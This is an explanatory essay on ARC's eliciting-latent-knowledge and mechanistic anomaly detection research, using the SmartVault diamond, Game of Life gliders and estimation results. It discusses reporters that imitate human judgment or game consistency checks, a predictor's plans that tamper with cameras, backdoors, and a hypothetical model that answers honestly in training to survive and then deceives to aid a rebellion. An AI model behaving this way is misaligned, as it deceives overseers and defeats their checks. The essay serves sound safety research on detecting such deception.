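# Telling real observations from tampered ones by explaining a model's predictions

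## The vault, the predictor and the question of what the model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a model represents internally but does not state in its output. The problem is most serious when people judge an AI system's plans by predicted sensor readings, because a plan can tamper with the sensors and improve the readings without improving the world. A model that reliably predicts these readings must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, but its prediction contains only the good readings.

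Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that would keep working on systems far more capable than people. By the end of 2022, ARC had put nearly all its work on the problem into finding out why a model normally predicts good readings on data that people trust, then checking whether a new prediction arises for the same reason. Asking the model about the diamond would be simpler, but most of the 2021 report deals with why asking might fail.

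### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it. The system's main part is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of this predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

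A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated, and the owner can then judge them only by the predicted picture of a diamond on its pedestal. The plan that produces this picture may involve replacing the diamond with a fake or altering the camera's feed. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the simplest example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Alexander stressed that this could happen even if the system were far cleverer than any thief, because training rewards whatever people approve, people approve pictures of diamonds, and the system can produce one by cooperating with the thief.

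Tampering here means any intervention that makes sensors show a good outcome whether or not the outcome is real. When it succeeds, the pixels are the same as they would be for a real good outcome, so studying the predicted footage more closely cannot help. More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues thought extra sensors were sensible but did not want to rely on them, because sophisticated enough plans might defeat them all, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

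The two cases differ inside the predictor. After the thief has gone, a working camera shows a bare pedestal, while a taped-over one shows a diamond. If the camera was taped over, a predictor that represented the theft but not the tape would wrongly predict a bare pedestal. A predictor that represented neither would correctly predict a diamond, but only by luck, and it could not stay accurate over many different thefts.

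### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues imagined giving the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation that works out what is happening to answer questions in ordinary language. The owner could ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room and drop the plan if the answer is "no", without needing to understand how the tampering works. To train the reporter, people gather situations they fully understand, perhaps ones where a weak AI is at the controls and its attempts at tampering are obvious, and reward answers that match their own. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly in situations they cannot follow.

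Two very different reporters would perform well in this training. The description of these reporters assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the footage so far and the planned actions), computes probabilities for the rest, and uses them to predict the footage to come. The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the labelers' might include one for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

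A direct translator computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and answers based on what it finds. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It infers what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they earn the same score and the training data don't favor the translator. If people mislabel even a few cases, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. When a photograph covers the lens and no person would notice it, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

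Better data helps only up to a point. Suppose the person who operates the vault also labels the result, so the labels reflect tricks an onlooker would miss. The operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, while the onlooker checks for three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the onlooker now loses points. A reporter that simulates an ideally thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, loses none, but it would still miss an attack that relies on transistor physics nobody understands. A preference for simple reporters can also fail. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, locating the diamond in its representation could be more complex than imitating a person, and the preference would then select the reporter that imitates a person.

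### When a model counts as knowing

The objection to the human simulator is that it gives a false answer although the model knows better. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knows" and did not expect one before they had a solution. They offered seven informal conditions, none of which is necessary for knowledge. But a case that clearly meets all of them is strong evidence that the model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

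Suppose a thief has removed the diamond and is feeding a stored picture of it into the camera's output line. The predictor correctly predicts that the screen will show a diamond. When asked whether the camera shows what is in the room, the reporter outputs "yes". The conditions apply to this case as follows.

- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, both here and in the relevant training examples. The picture on the screen either comes from the room or it does not.
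- The two answers are far apart. "Yes" and "no" leave no borderline to argue over.
- The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. They know that a stored picture goes on showing a diamond after the diamond has left.
- The model has a full grasp of how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about cameras and tampering, hypothetical cases included, and it answers correctly wherever people can check.
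- The fact matters to the model's loss, the penalty that training minimises. With the diamond gone, the best forecast is a bare pedestal if the camera works and a diamond if the stored picture is running.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss. An internal signal might rise whenever a plan diverts the camera's output, and switch the forecast from bare pedestal to diamond.
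- On this particular input, the model's output earns a much lower loss in the real world than it would if the reporter's answer were true, and it does so because of that same feature.

A predictor that missed both tonight's theft and tonight's tampering could still be right by luck and meet the conditions about the question, the wording and the relevance to the loss. The two requirements about the internal signal rule this out. The signal must be needed to explain the predictor's good record over many thefts, which would be worse if the signal didn't correlate with tampering, and also to explain its success tonight. Neither requirement uses the word "explanation", but together they make knowledge depend on what we must cite to explain the model's good predictions.

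Whether the requirement about the particular input is met depends on a counterfactual that the paper leaves open. If the theft still happens and only the stored picture is removed, the camera shows a bare pedestal, the forecast fails badly, and the requirement is met. If the theft is removed as well, the camera shows a diamond and the forecast does just as well as before, so the requirement is not met. A similar problem arises if the owner asks whether the diamond is in the room. While the stored picture runs, the screen looks the same with or without the diamond, so the forecast's success is no evidence that the predictor has kept track of it, though it may have. The conditions therefore fit knowledge of the tampering better than knowledge of the theft, and an owner deciding whether to trust the camera mainly needs the former.

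### From consistent answers to the reasons for them

ARC came to explanation through a different problem, which was how to tell the two reporters apart without labels. People have many expectations about how facts fit together. For example, dropped objects usually fall, and a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is probably still there after eleven. A reporter's answers across many situations should match these expectations, and Christiano and colleagues called this consistency.

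A human simulator can be detected here. In one of the report's examples, an innocuous-looking action is really the first step in corrupting the camera. Given that action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who notice the action still put the chance of tampering at only 1%. A direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities and treats the two events as independent. A human simulator has to explain why the diamond looks safe in half the cases. People find the two explanations equally unlikely, so it divides those cases evenly, giving 25% tampering, 25% real defence, and almost never both. If two events that frequent were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The missing overlap results from human inference, and training could penalise it.

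A reporter could learn to remove the trace. It could simulate a person, predict which correlations would look suspicious, and adjust its answers until those correlations disappear. In the report's sketch of this strategy, the resulting answers look more consistent than honest ones, so checking for consistency does not guarantee that the reporter is a translator.

Three kinds of reporter might give equally coherent answers for different reasons, and the appendix on "reasons" for consistency proposes to examine those reasons. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor already has internal structure that matches the expected relationships, and the translator exposes that structure. A human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for stories that fit what people expect. A reporter that games the checks is consistent because it computes what the training process will check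 for.

The working definition of a reason was a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way, called "just because", is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the results. Often a shorter account is enough. If one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in the room at eleven", and a large enough weight connects them, then that weight explains the expected relationship with much less computation. Such an account may need supporting facts, such as the usual range of each neuron, and these may need verifying too. Other definitions considered included that a reason is a chain of local relationships that adds up to the larger one, or that reasons are fundamentally about which variables are independent of each other.

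The report suggested three ways to use the reasons for a reporter's consistency, once they could be found. Training might favour reporters whose consistency has a simple reason. It might favour reasons that rest on facts about the predictor over reasons that rest on facts about the reporter. Or it might treat a reason as evidence that the predictor and people are reasoning about the same reality and the reporter matches up the corresponding parts. The strength of that evidence would depend on how much more likely the reason is under this hypothesis than for a random reporter. A human simulator should do poorly by this measure, since its internal search for coherent stories already explains why its answers are consistent. The report expressed more excitement about this direction than about any other it covered, but called it "pretty vague".

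A year later, this approach had become the main line of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which Christiano wrote about joint work with Xu, still looks for the reasons behind predictions but gives the reporter a smaller role. It now seeks to explain a pattern in the predictor's output, in which several cameras at different angles show what looks like one diamond that does not change from frame to frame. An explanation accounts for how often the pattern occurs in terms of the model's weights and inputs, without appealing to how training produced the weights. "The model was trained to match what cameras show" is true of both the honest picture and the tampered one, so it cannot separate them. ARC describes the method as pointing to latent structure in a model by searching for the reason behind correlations in the output.

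In the comments on the post, Christiano also connected the approach to an appendix of the 2021 report about what he and his colleagues really wanted from an honest answer. The appendix lists ways in which footage of healthy people could be misleading. The data may not come from the camera, the camera may be filming a moving picture, or the figures in the room may be automata or people trained to act happy. In each case, the footage looks ordinary only because someone made it look that way. Christiano and colleagues asked only that a solution distinguish the ordinary causal history from all of these. It did not have to describe what happened in the other cases, and they would have accepted even "it just happened by chance."

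### Knowing of the tampering, or only departing from the normal reason

Two easily confused criteria have come out of this. Under the first, which may be called the knowledge criterion, the model knows of the tampering if the tampering is part of the best explanation of its prediction. The second, the normal-reason criterion, does not use the word "knows". It starts with a trusted set of situations, the reference distribution, and the explanation for the pattern there, which is the normal reason. It then classifies each new prediction by whether the prediction arises for that reason.

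ARC proposed the normal-reason criterion in almost those terms in the 2022 post. Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) keeps the criterion, saying that ARC hopes to catch tampering by noticing that an "abnormal mechanism" produced the model's report.

The clearest statement of the knowledge criterion comes from a critic, Ramana Kumar, who argued in a comment on the 2022 post that nobody could ever find a counterexample to the approach. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its safe-looking prediction still applies, and Kumar held that such knowledge rules out the usual explanation. On this reading, ARC had simply defined "the predictor knows P" to mean that a mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from P in the predictor's world model, and had then declared the problem solved. Kumar's wording is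 looser than the knowledge criterion because it requires only that some explanation start from P, not that the best one does. Under that wording, a far-fetched explanation that happens to mention tampering would count as knowledge.

Christiano did not accept the definition. He proposed in reply that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour on the training set also applies to the present input, then the model does not know that anything weird is happening. (A heuristic argument, in ARC's usage, is an explanation that estimates a quantity by treating things as independent until there is a reason to link them. Unlike a proof, it is open to revision.) Equivalently, if the model does know that something weird is happening, at least one small heuristic argument that explains its behaviour on the training set will not apply to the present input. This ties knowledge to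 a departure from the normal reason for the model's behaviour, without requiring anyone to find "tampering" in the explanation. The claim could be false. Someone might describe a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no heuristic argument separates them, or one that carries out a complex plan to tamper with its sensors while every such argument still applies. Christiano was ready to drop the word "know" if it caused trouble, and to search directly for cases of the second kind.

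That answers the objection that the approach cannot fail, but nobody in this exchange defends the knowledge criterion. ARC came closest to such a criterion with the two conditions about an internal feature in the 2021 report, but it presented them as evidence of knowledge, never as a definition.

An overseer would learn different things from the two. A positive verdict under the knowledge criterion identifies the problem as tampering with the camera. To reach that verdict, however, the overseer has to recognise part of the explanation *as* tampering, and the explanation is in the predictor's terms, which may be voltages, atoms or something with no human name. The direct translator was supposed to match those terms to human ones. Kumar takes this matching for granted in the phrase about P in the predictor's world model. Christiano did not expect trained models to be world models in that sense,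 or explanations of them to use human concepts.

The criterion must apply to the explanation of a single prediction, not of the general pattern across the training set. As the Alignment Research Center noted, tampering may have some small probability even in a training set that contains no example of it, so the best explanation of the general pattern would include tampering among its mechanisms. If that were enough to flag tampering, every untampered picture of a diamond would be flagged.

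An alarm under the normal-reason criterion carries less information. It means that this picture of a diamond did not come about in the usual way, which is true of a taped-over lens and may be equally true of a brilliant new defence. That can be enough for an owner choosing among plans, because she can pass over the plan without finding out which it was. The verdict "normal" is more useful to her, provided that the diamonds in the reference distribution were really there. It gives her grounds to think that this one is there too, without anyone having to read the predictor's internal language.

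The two criteria can disagree. An honest defence of a new kind passes the knowledge criterion but may fail the normal-reason one. If tampering was routine in the reference data, a tampered picture may pass the normal-reason criterion even though it fails the knowledge one. Neither criterion helps if the predictor handles tampered and honest scenes through indistinguishable mechanisms, in which case it is doubtful that the model knows of the tampering.

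Kumar also worried that because an explanation of the predictor describes its circuits, it could miss tampering. The predictor's version of object permanence might be a group of circuits that happens to behave like object permanence on the training data. On a new input, those circuits could operate as usual even though the diamond was gone, and the verdict would be "normal". Christiano doubted that this can happen and asked for a concrete example, including what would make the diamond look undisturbed and which circuit would cover both that event and an ordinary quiet night. If the predictor is wrong and the camera will not show a diamond, developers can correct it by training on the new footage. The dangerous case requires the predictor to be right about the footage for a new reason while its circuits operate as usual. The commenters did not produce a worked-out example, though it would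 have been hard for either side to settle the point without a precise definition of "explanation".

Both criteria require that definition and a way to find explanations in real networks. A footnote in Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as the organisation's executive director, discusses using explanations to pick out the causes of regularities. He still believes in this use, but ARC has not spent much time on it lately because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself.

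## Testing a prediction against its normal reason

Christiano's procedure starts by assuming that the reference distribution contains no tampering. The predictor must also forecast situations from this distribution reasonably well, or there would be no reliable pattern to explain.

The next step is to choose the pattern. The steady diamond that several cameras show from matching angles is a good choice, because it determines the values of millions of pixels and very little besides a diamond normally produces it. "Something bright in the middle of the frame" would be much worse, because lamps and reflections also produce it, so an explanation of it would have to cover them too.

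An algorithm then has to find the normal reason for this pattern. Christiano calls this reason π. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the last task is to check whether π captures the forecast, meaning that the steps π relies on occur in this case. If they do not, the forecast arose in some other way or by coincidence.

### Mechanistic and teleological explanations

The normal reason must be what Christiano calls a mechanistic explanation, which explains the prediction in terms of the model's weights and inputs. A teleological explanation appeals to training, and so cannot separate real pictures from tampered ones. The mechanistic explanation should be able to leave training out, because training affects the output only through the weights.

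Two predictors with the same teleological explanation can have different mechanistic ones. A simple predictor might represent the world as basic objects, including the diamond, that stay where they are. A more elaborate predictor might simulate physics, so that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off them. The test must use the explanation that holds for the particular predictor, which may differ from a person's explanation of why diamonds stay put.

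For the predictor that simulates physics, Christiano did not expect anyone to prove that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next. The explanation has to be weaker than a proof, and much of ARC's work since then has been on finding what kind of explanation that could be.

### How much of a deviation is normal

The general form of the test uses a function f that runs the model on an input and returns a number for some property of the output, such as whether the predicted footage shows a diamond. On the reference set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x\*, Christiano wants to know how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

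Both numbers in the subtraction are easy to get. Running the model on x\* gives f(x\*), and averaging its outputs over D gives a good estimate of E[f]. Dividing the difference among reasons is the hard part.

The division is exact in a toy predictor with two internal signals, u and v, where f = u + v. The signal u is 1 when the diamond is on its pedestal and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 when a stored picture is feeding the screen and 0 otherwise. In the reference set, the staff remove the diamond for cleaning half the time and nobody touches the cameras. Then u is 1 in half the cases, v is always 0, E[f] is 0.5, and all the variation in f comes from u. Now suppose the predictor forecasts a diamond for two new inputs.

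| New input | u | v | f | Deviation | Part from u | Part from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, cameras untouched | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Diamond stolen, stored picture on screen | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

Both rows have the same output and deviation. The normal reason accounts for the whole deviation in the honest case but none of it in the tampered case, where it pushes the output in the opposite direction.

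This works because f is a sum. A more realistic predictor would forecast one diamond if either or both signals were on. When a stored picture plays in front of a diamond that is still there, switching off either signal leaves the forecast unchanged, so it is no longer obvious how much of the deviation to attribute to each signal. Christiano therefore described the goal as a nonlinear form of attribution, and did not expect the explanations of real models to separate neatly into terms.

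Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, while Christiano's test looks for outliers in how f handles an input. If a bird gets into the vault, the footage is unlike anything in D, so an outlier detector raises an alarm. But if the predictor's forecast of the diamond doesn't depend on the bird, u is 1, v is 0, and the forecast arises in the normal way. Conversely, a plan may look like hundreds of plans in D except for one innocuous-looking action that happens to switch the camera feed. The model can handle such a plan abnormally even though the plan looks ordinary.

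Checking which parts of the network are active would not be enough either. Christiano imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips and predicts videos accurately in training only because it has concluded that this is how to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but the outputs vary for different reasons. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed; in the rebellion, they vary with its strategy. Christiano hoped that a test based on these reasons could tell the two behaviours apart.

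### Two sensors in the Game of Life

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the procedure on a model simple enough to follow completely. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update together in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears four steps later one square to the right and one square down.

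Imaginary scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A sensor fires when its cell is alive. Each fires on 0.1% of timesteps, so if they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They suspect that some object travels from A to B and call it a "glider", but they don't know the game's rules or what a glider looks like. They train a model that turns random bits into a series of readings for both sensors, and the model reproduces the higher rate of B firing 100 steps after A.

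In the notation above, f is 1 when the joint pattern occurs at a given timestep and 0 otherwise, the inputs are the random bits, and E[f] is 0.0001. When the pattern occurs on a new input, the deviation is 0.9999, so a reason for the deviation is practically a reason for the pattern.

Suppose the model uses its random bits to fill a large grid, with each cell alive with probability 10%, then runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reports the two sensor cells. The first attempt at an explanation treats all cells as independent at every step, which gives each cell a 10% chance of being alive at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The calculation is exact for the first step, but 0.75% is much too low because neighbouring cells are no longer independent after that step. By the fourth step the calculated chance is below one in a billion, whereas real grids settle into stable debris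 called ash. More importantly, the calculation contains no link between A and B, so it doesn't explain the excess.

The second attempt links A and B through a glider. The starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. A simple count gives the same figure, because five particular cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider heading in a given direction has four shapes, one for each step of its cycle. By the first calculation, most cells soon die, so the glider probably meets nothing on its way. If it starts on the correct diagonal, then under the rules of the game it passes A and, 100 steps later, B. ARC concludes that the joint pattern should occur on about 0.004% of timesteps.

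This is forty times the rate under independence but only two-fifths of the observed rate. ARC notes that gliders can also form later, which would raise the estimate, and that more ash is in the way than the first calculation assumes, which would lower it. The count of starting shapes also ignores the cells around the glider. Requiring the other 20 cells of the surrounding five-by-five block to start out dead would cut it about eightfold. These errors don't matter for showing how the test works, but an explanation that leaves more than half of the pattern unexplained could not be used in practice. The scientists in the example later require an explanation to account for 99.9% of the correlation.

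The argument relies on a glider forming in the model's grid and nothing getting in its way. To test a new occurrence of the joint pattern, the scientists check whether both happened.

- A glider in the starting grid crosses empty cells, passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. Both events occurred, so the explanation captures the pattern.
- One glider passes A and a different one happens to pass B at the right moment. No single glider had a clear run from A to B, so the pattern is a coincidence.
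- A glider passes A and hits debris, and the wreckage happens to produce a new glider that heads for B. A glider formed, but something got in its way, so the explanation does not capture this pattern either.

The sensors give the same readings in all three cases, which can be distinguished only by the model's grid. If coincidences occur at the rate that independence implies, they make up about 1% of joint patterns, so calling every joint pattern a glider would be wrong about 1% of the time. The first check also rejects a real glider that came from a glider gun, a structure that emits a stream of gliders, because the argument covers only gliders in the starting grid.

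A person could read this argument and work out that a "glider" is a pattern of five cells. ARC does not want to depend on this kind of understanding, since people may be unable to understand the corresponding argument for a system with trillions of parameters. The check requires only the list of events in the argument and a record of the model's computation, which an algorithm could compare without anyone learning what a glider is.

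The choice of pattern matters here too. A fuller argument for the joint pattern would list coincidence among the ways it can occur, so coincidences would count as normal. The scientists can avoid this by explaining the correlation between the sensors, which is the excess of 0.0099 percentage points over the independent rate. Gliders contribute most of that excess and coincidences contribute none. But a correlation is a property of many runs, and a single run has only one set of readings. ARC said it was unclear what the correlation on a single example means, though it thought the idea could make sense for some kinds of argument.

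### Explanations weaker than proofs

Both accounts of the sensors are heuristic arguments, and a later discovery, such as how much ash a typical grid contains, would change the estimate again. Researchers can build such an argument for a neural network layer by layer. Covariance propagation treats the activations in each layer as if they came from a multivariate normal distribution, which is fully described by a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair. It uses these numbers and the weights to compute approximate means and covariances for the next layer, and so on up to the output. For the toy predictor above, it gives the variance of f as the variance of u plus the variance of v plus twice their covariance, and only the first term is above zero on D. An argument of this kind has separate parts, and researchers can hope to measure how large each part is on a single input. In 2022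 Christiano reported that ARC was trying to do this for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model, in the special case where covariance propagation correctly predicts how much the model's output varies on clean data.

Sampling has no such pieces. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives the example of a network that takes strings of n bits. A simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A sampler estimates the average as 1. An estimator that reasons only from the network's structure should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is close to zero when n is large, because it has no structural reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may answer 1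 only once it has that explanation.

Estimating an average without sampling makes sense for the normal-reason test, though it looks perverse if one wants only the average. A sampled average shows that there is some reason for the behaviour but not what the reason is, so there is nothing to check on a new input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls estimates that avoid extrapolating from samples mechanistic, although it has no formal definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one ARC researcher's personal account, gives the working rule that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every component of a network as well as to its final output.

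Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is another candidate for a definition of explanation. It starts from a proposed account of what a network computes. Wherever the account implies that an internal activation could come from a different input without affecting the result, the method makes that swap. It then measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. If most of it is, the account has probably left out little that matters. Christiano thought that causal scrubbing could replace heuristic arguments in the test, and he expected similar difficulties. One is that the score measures how well an account does over many inputs, so the test would need a further rule to decide whether the account holds for x\*.

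### Estimating a network's average output

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* notes that if a network has to choose among ten numbers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. Anyone can make this estimate without looking at the weights. ARC therefore needed a standard for when such an estimate is good enough, and since 2025 its main standard has been sampling.

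ARC calls the resulting conjecture the matching sampling principle. If you run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read it. In the simplest version of the principle, the explanation could just state the average. ARC's actual version prevents this by asking the estimator a random question from a large family of questions about the network, so a single memorised answer is of little use.

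The strongest published result is for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of such a network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it. The method, cumulant propagation, extends covariance propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, updates them at each layer using the weights and a series approximation to the activation function, and returns the mean at the final layer. Tracking higher orders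 takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, reduces the error.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and large width n, the fastest version needs about n times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required accuracy is at least roughly what n² samples would give. They also tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide with the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. It beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling at the highest order they tried.

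Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a threshold, so that the average became the probability of crossing it. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computing, cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. This matters for safety because the behaviour people most want to rule out may never turn up in a sample.

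Depth is the main weakness. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invited others to improve on them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. In the first main phase, though, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width. The second-phase networks have the same ratio as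 the four-layer networks on which the method beat sampling, while the first-phase ratio was eight times higher.

ARC had also hoped for a stronger principle, under which a mechanistic estimator would always do strictly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this principle, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup, holds for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. However, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and proved that such a speedup is not always possible. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that the estimator match sampling.

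### From averages to single forecasts

Cumulant propagation gives the normal-reason test a better way to compute E[f], which was already the easy part. The test also requires dividing f(x\*) − E[f] among reasons. The gliders show what such a division might look like when the argument is a short list of events. In 2022, ARC thought a division was also possible for cumulant propagation, but was not sure that every heuristic argument allows one. The estimation results of 2025 and 2026 do not address that question.

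Those results also leave out the normal reason that the test is named after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about diamonds or cameras, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that the explanation π might as well be empty in this setting. ARC is betting that good methods for random networks can be adapted with each step of training. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* defends starting with random networks by pointing out that every network starts out random. Adapting the methods may be difficult, however. Cumulant propagation saves work by dropping the higher-order cumulants, which are small in wide random networks. In a network whose weights have been chosen or trained, the largest cumulants may be among those it drops.

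In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer. The explanation is a set of tables of coefficients that describe the trained function, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside the weights. ARC also conjectures that for any training method, there is a method that builds up an explanation by tracking training and uses a similar amount of computation. If so, explaining a predictor would roughly double the computation needed to produce it. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part that existing methods can handle. Nobody has yet done this for a network of any complexity. According to the 2026 account of ARC's research, the organisation does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it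 to correct an estimate.

The reference distribution is also a problem, because Wu and colleagues' inputs follow an exact formula, while the trusted situations in the vault are a finite set of recordings. ARC tentatively suggests allowing sampling to learn about the world but not about the model. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the weather or burglars' habits in that way. An overseer could then estimate from recordings how often the lights go out, and reason mechanistically about what the predictor does when they do. As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on the details.

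The same account describes anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, "mostly on the back burner" while the organisation works on understanding why models perform well at all. Its author knows of nobody who has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and could not spell out how it would work, though colleagues at ARC remain more optimistic. One difficulty is that the test lacks the clear measure of success that estimation has. Wu and colleagues could check their averages against about 17 billion samples per network, but sampling cannot show how much of a single prediction is due to a particular mechanism. Backdoors come closest to allowing such a check, because the researcher who plants the trigger knows which outputs it caused. Christiano recommended them as a first experimental problem for this reason, but noted that they are more artificial than the difference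 between a real diamond and a doctored camera.

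## Tampered cameras, fakes and replicas, case by case

Suppose that the reference distribution contains no tampering at all, and that the predictor works by simulating the vault's physics in detail. On an ordinary night it forecasts a steady diamond for a reason with four steps:

- Stability: the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement from frame to frame, because the arrangement sits in a potential well, a dip in energy too deep for small disturbances to shift it out.
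- Light: these atoms reflect light into the lens in the same way at every moment.
- Detection: the camera's photodetectors turn this light into a signal.
- Record: the signal reaches the dataset, so the footage really comes from the camera.

These events occur in the predictor's simulation, which is all the test covers. No known algorithm can run the test on such a predictor, so people have to work out the results by hand. ARC has done this for several cases. In most of the others, it is fairly clear which step does not occur.

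### From the lens to the dataset

A thief could cut the camera's cable and play a stored recording into the dataset. The diamond may still be stable and the camera may still detect its light, but the record step fails, so the verdict is "abnormal". People want this verdict even while the diamond is on its pedestal, because a careful thief would start the recording an hour before touching anything. An alarm during that hour would be correct, because it means only that the footage is no longer evidence about the diamond, not that the diamond is gone.

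If the photodetectors fail, the detection step fails too. A camera with dead photodetectors should show a black frame, so a picture of a diamond suggests tampering. But some cameras repeat the last good frame when they crash, and such a camera would keep showing the diamond even if nobody had tampered with it. The test flags this fault too, because it checks only whether light became a signal. Flagging it is correct, since the picture would stay the same even if a thief walked in.

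A moving picture held in front of the lens breaks the light step, because the camera works but the light comes from a screen. A still photograph is harder to exclude. Paper and ink are also a stable arrangement of atoms, and they reflect light into a working camera in the same way at every moment. A photograph taped in front of the lens would therefore satisfy the normal reason if that reason required only that light from some stable arrangement of atoms reach a working camera. The reason has to require light from the same arrangement throughout. The photograph then fails at the moment of taping, when the light starts coming from paper instead of the diamond. If there are several cameras, the thief also needs a photograph for each, and the angles match because the thief took matching pictures, rather than because the cameras are pointed at one object, as they normally are.

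Adding sensors doesn't change this reasoning. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC imagined an AI that had killed nearly everyone and hacked all the cameras and heartbeat monitors. One survivor, shut in a box with access to every sensor people ever made, could not tell from the readings whether anyone outside was alive. But a model that predicted those readings correctly might do so by taking the hacking into account, and the test could then distinguish them from untampered ones.

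### Swapped diamonds, chairs and ships

Christiano described a heist in which nobody touches the camera. A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, which at thirty frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds. The light, detection and record steps all occur, and the camera shows exactly what is in the room. An owner who asked only whether the camera was working would be told, truthfully, that it was.

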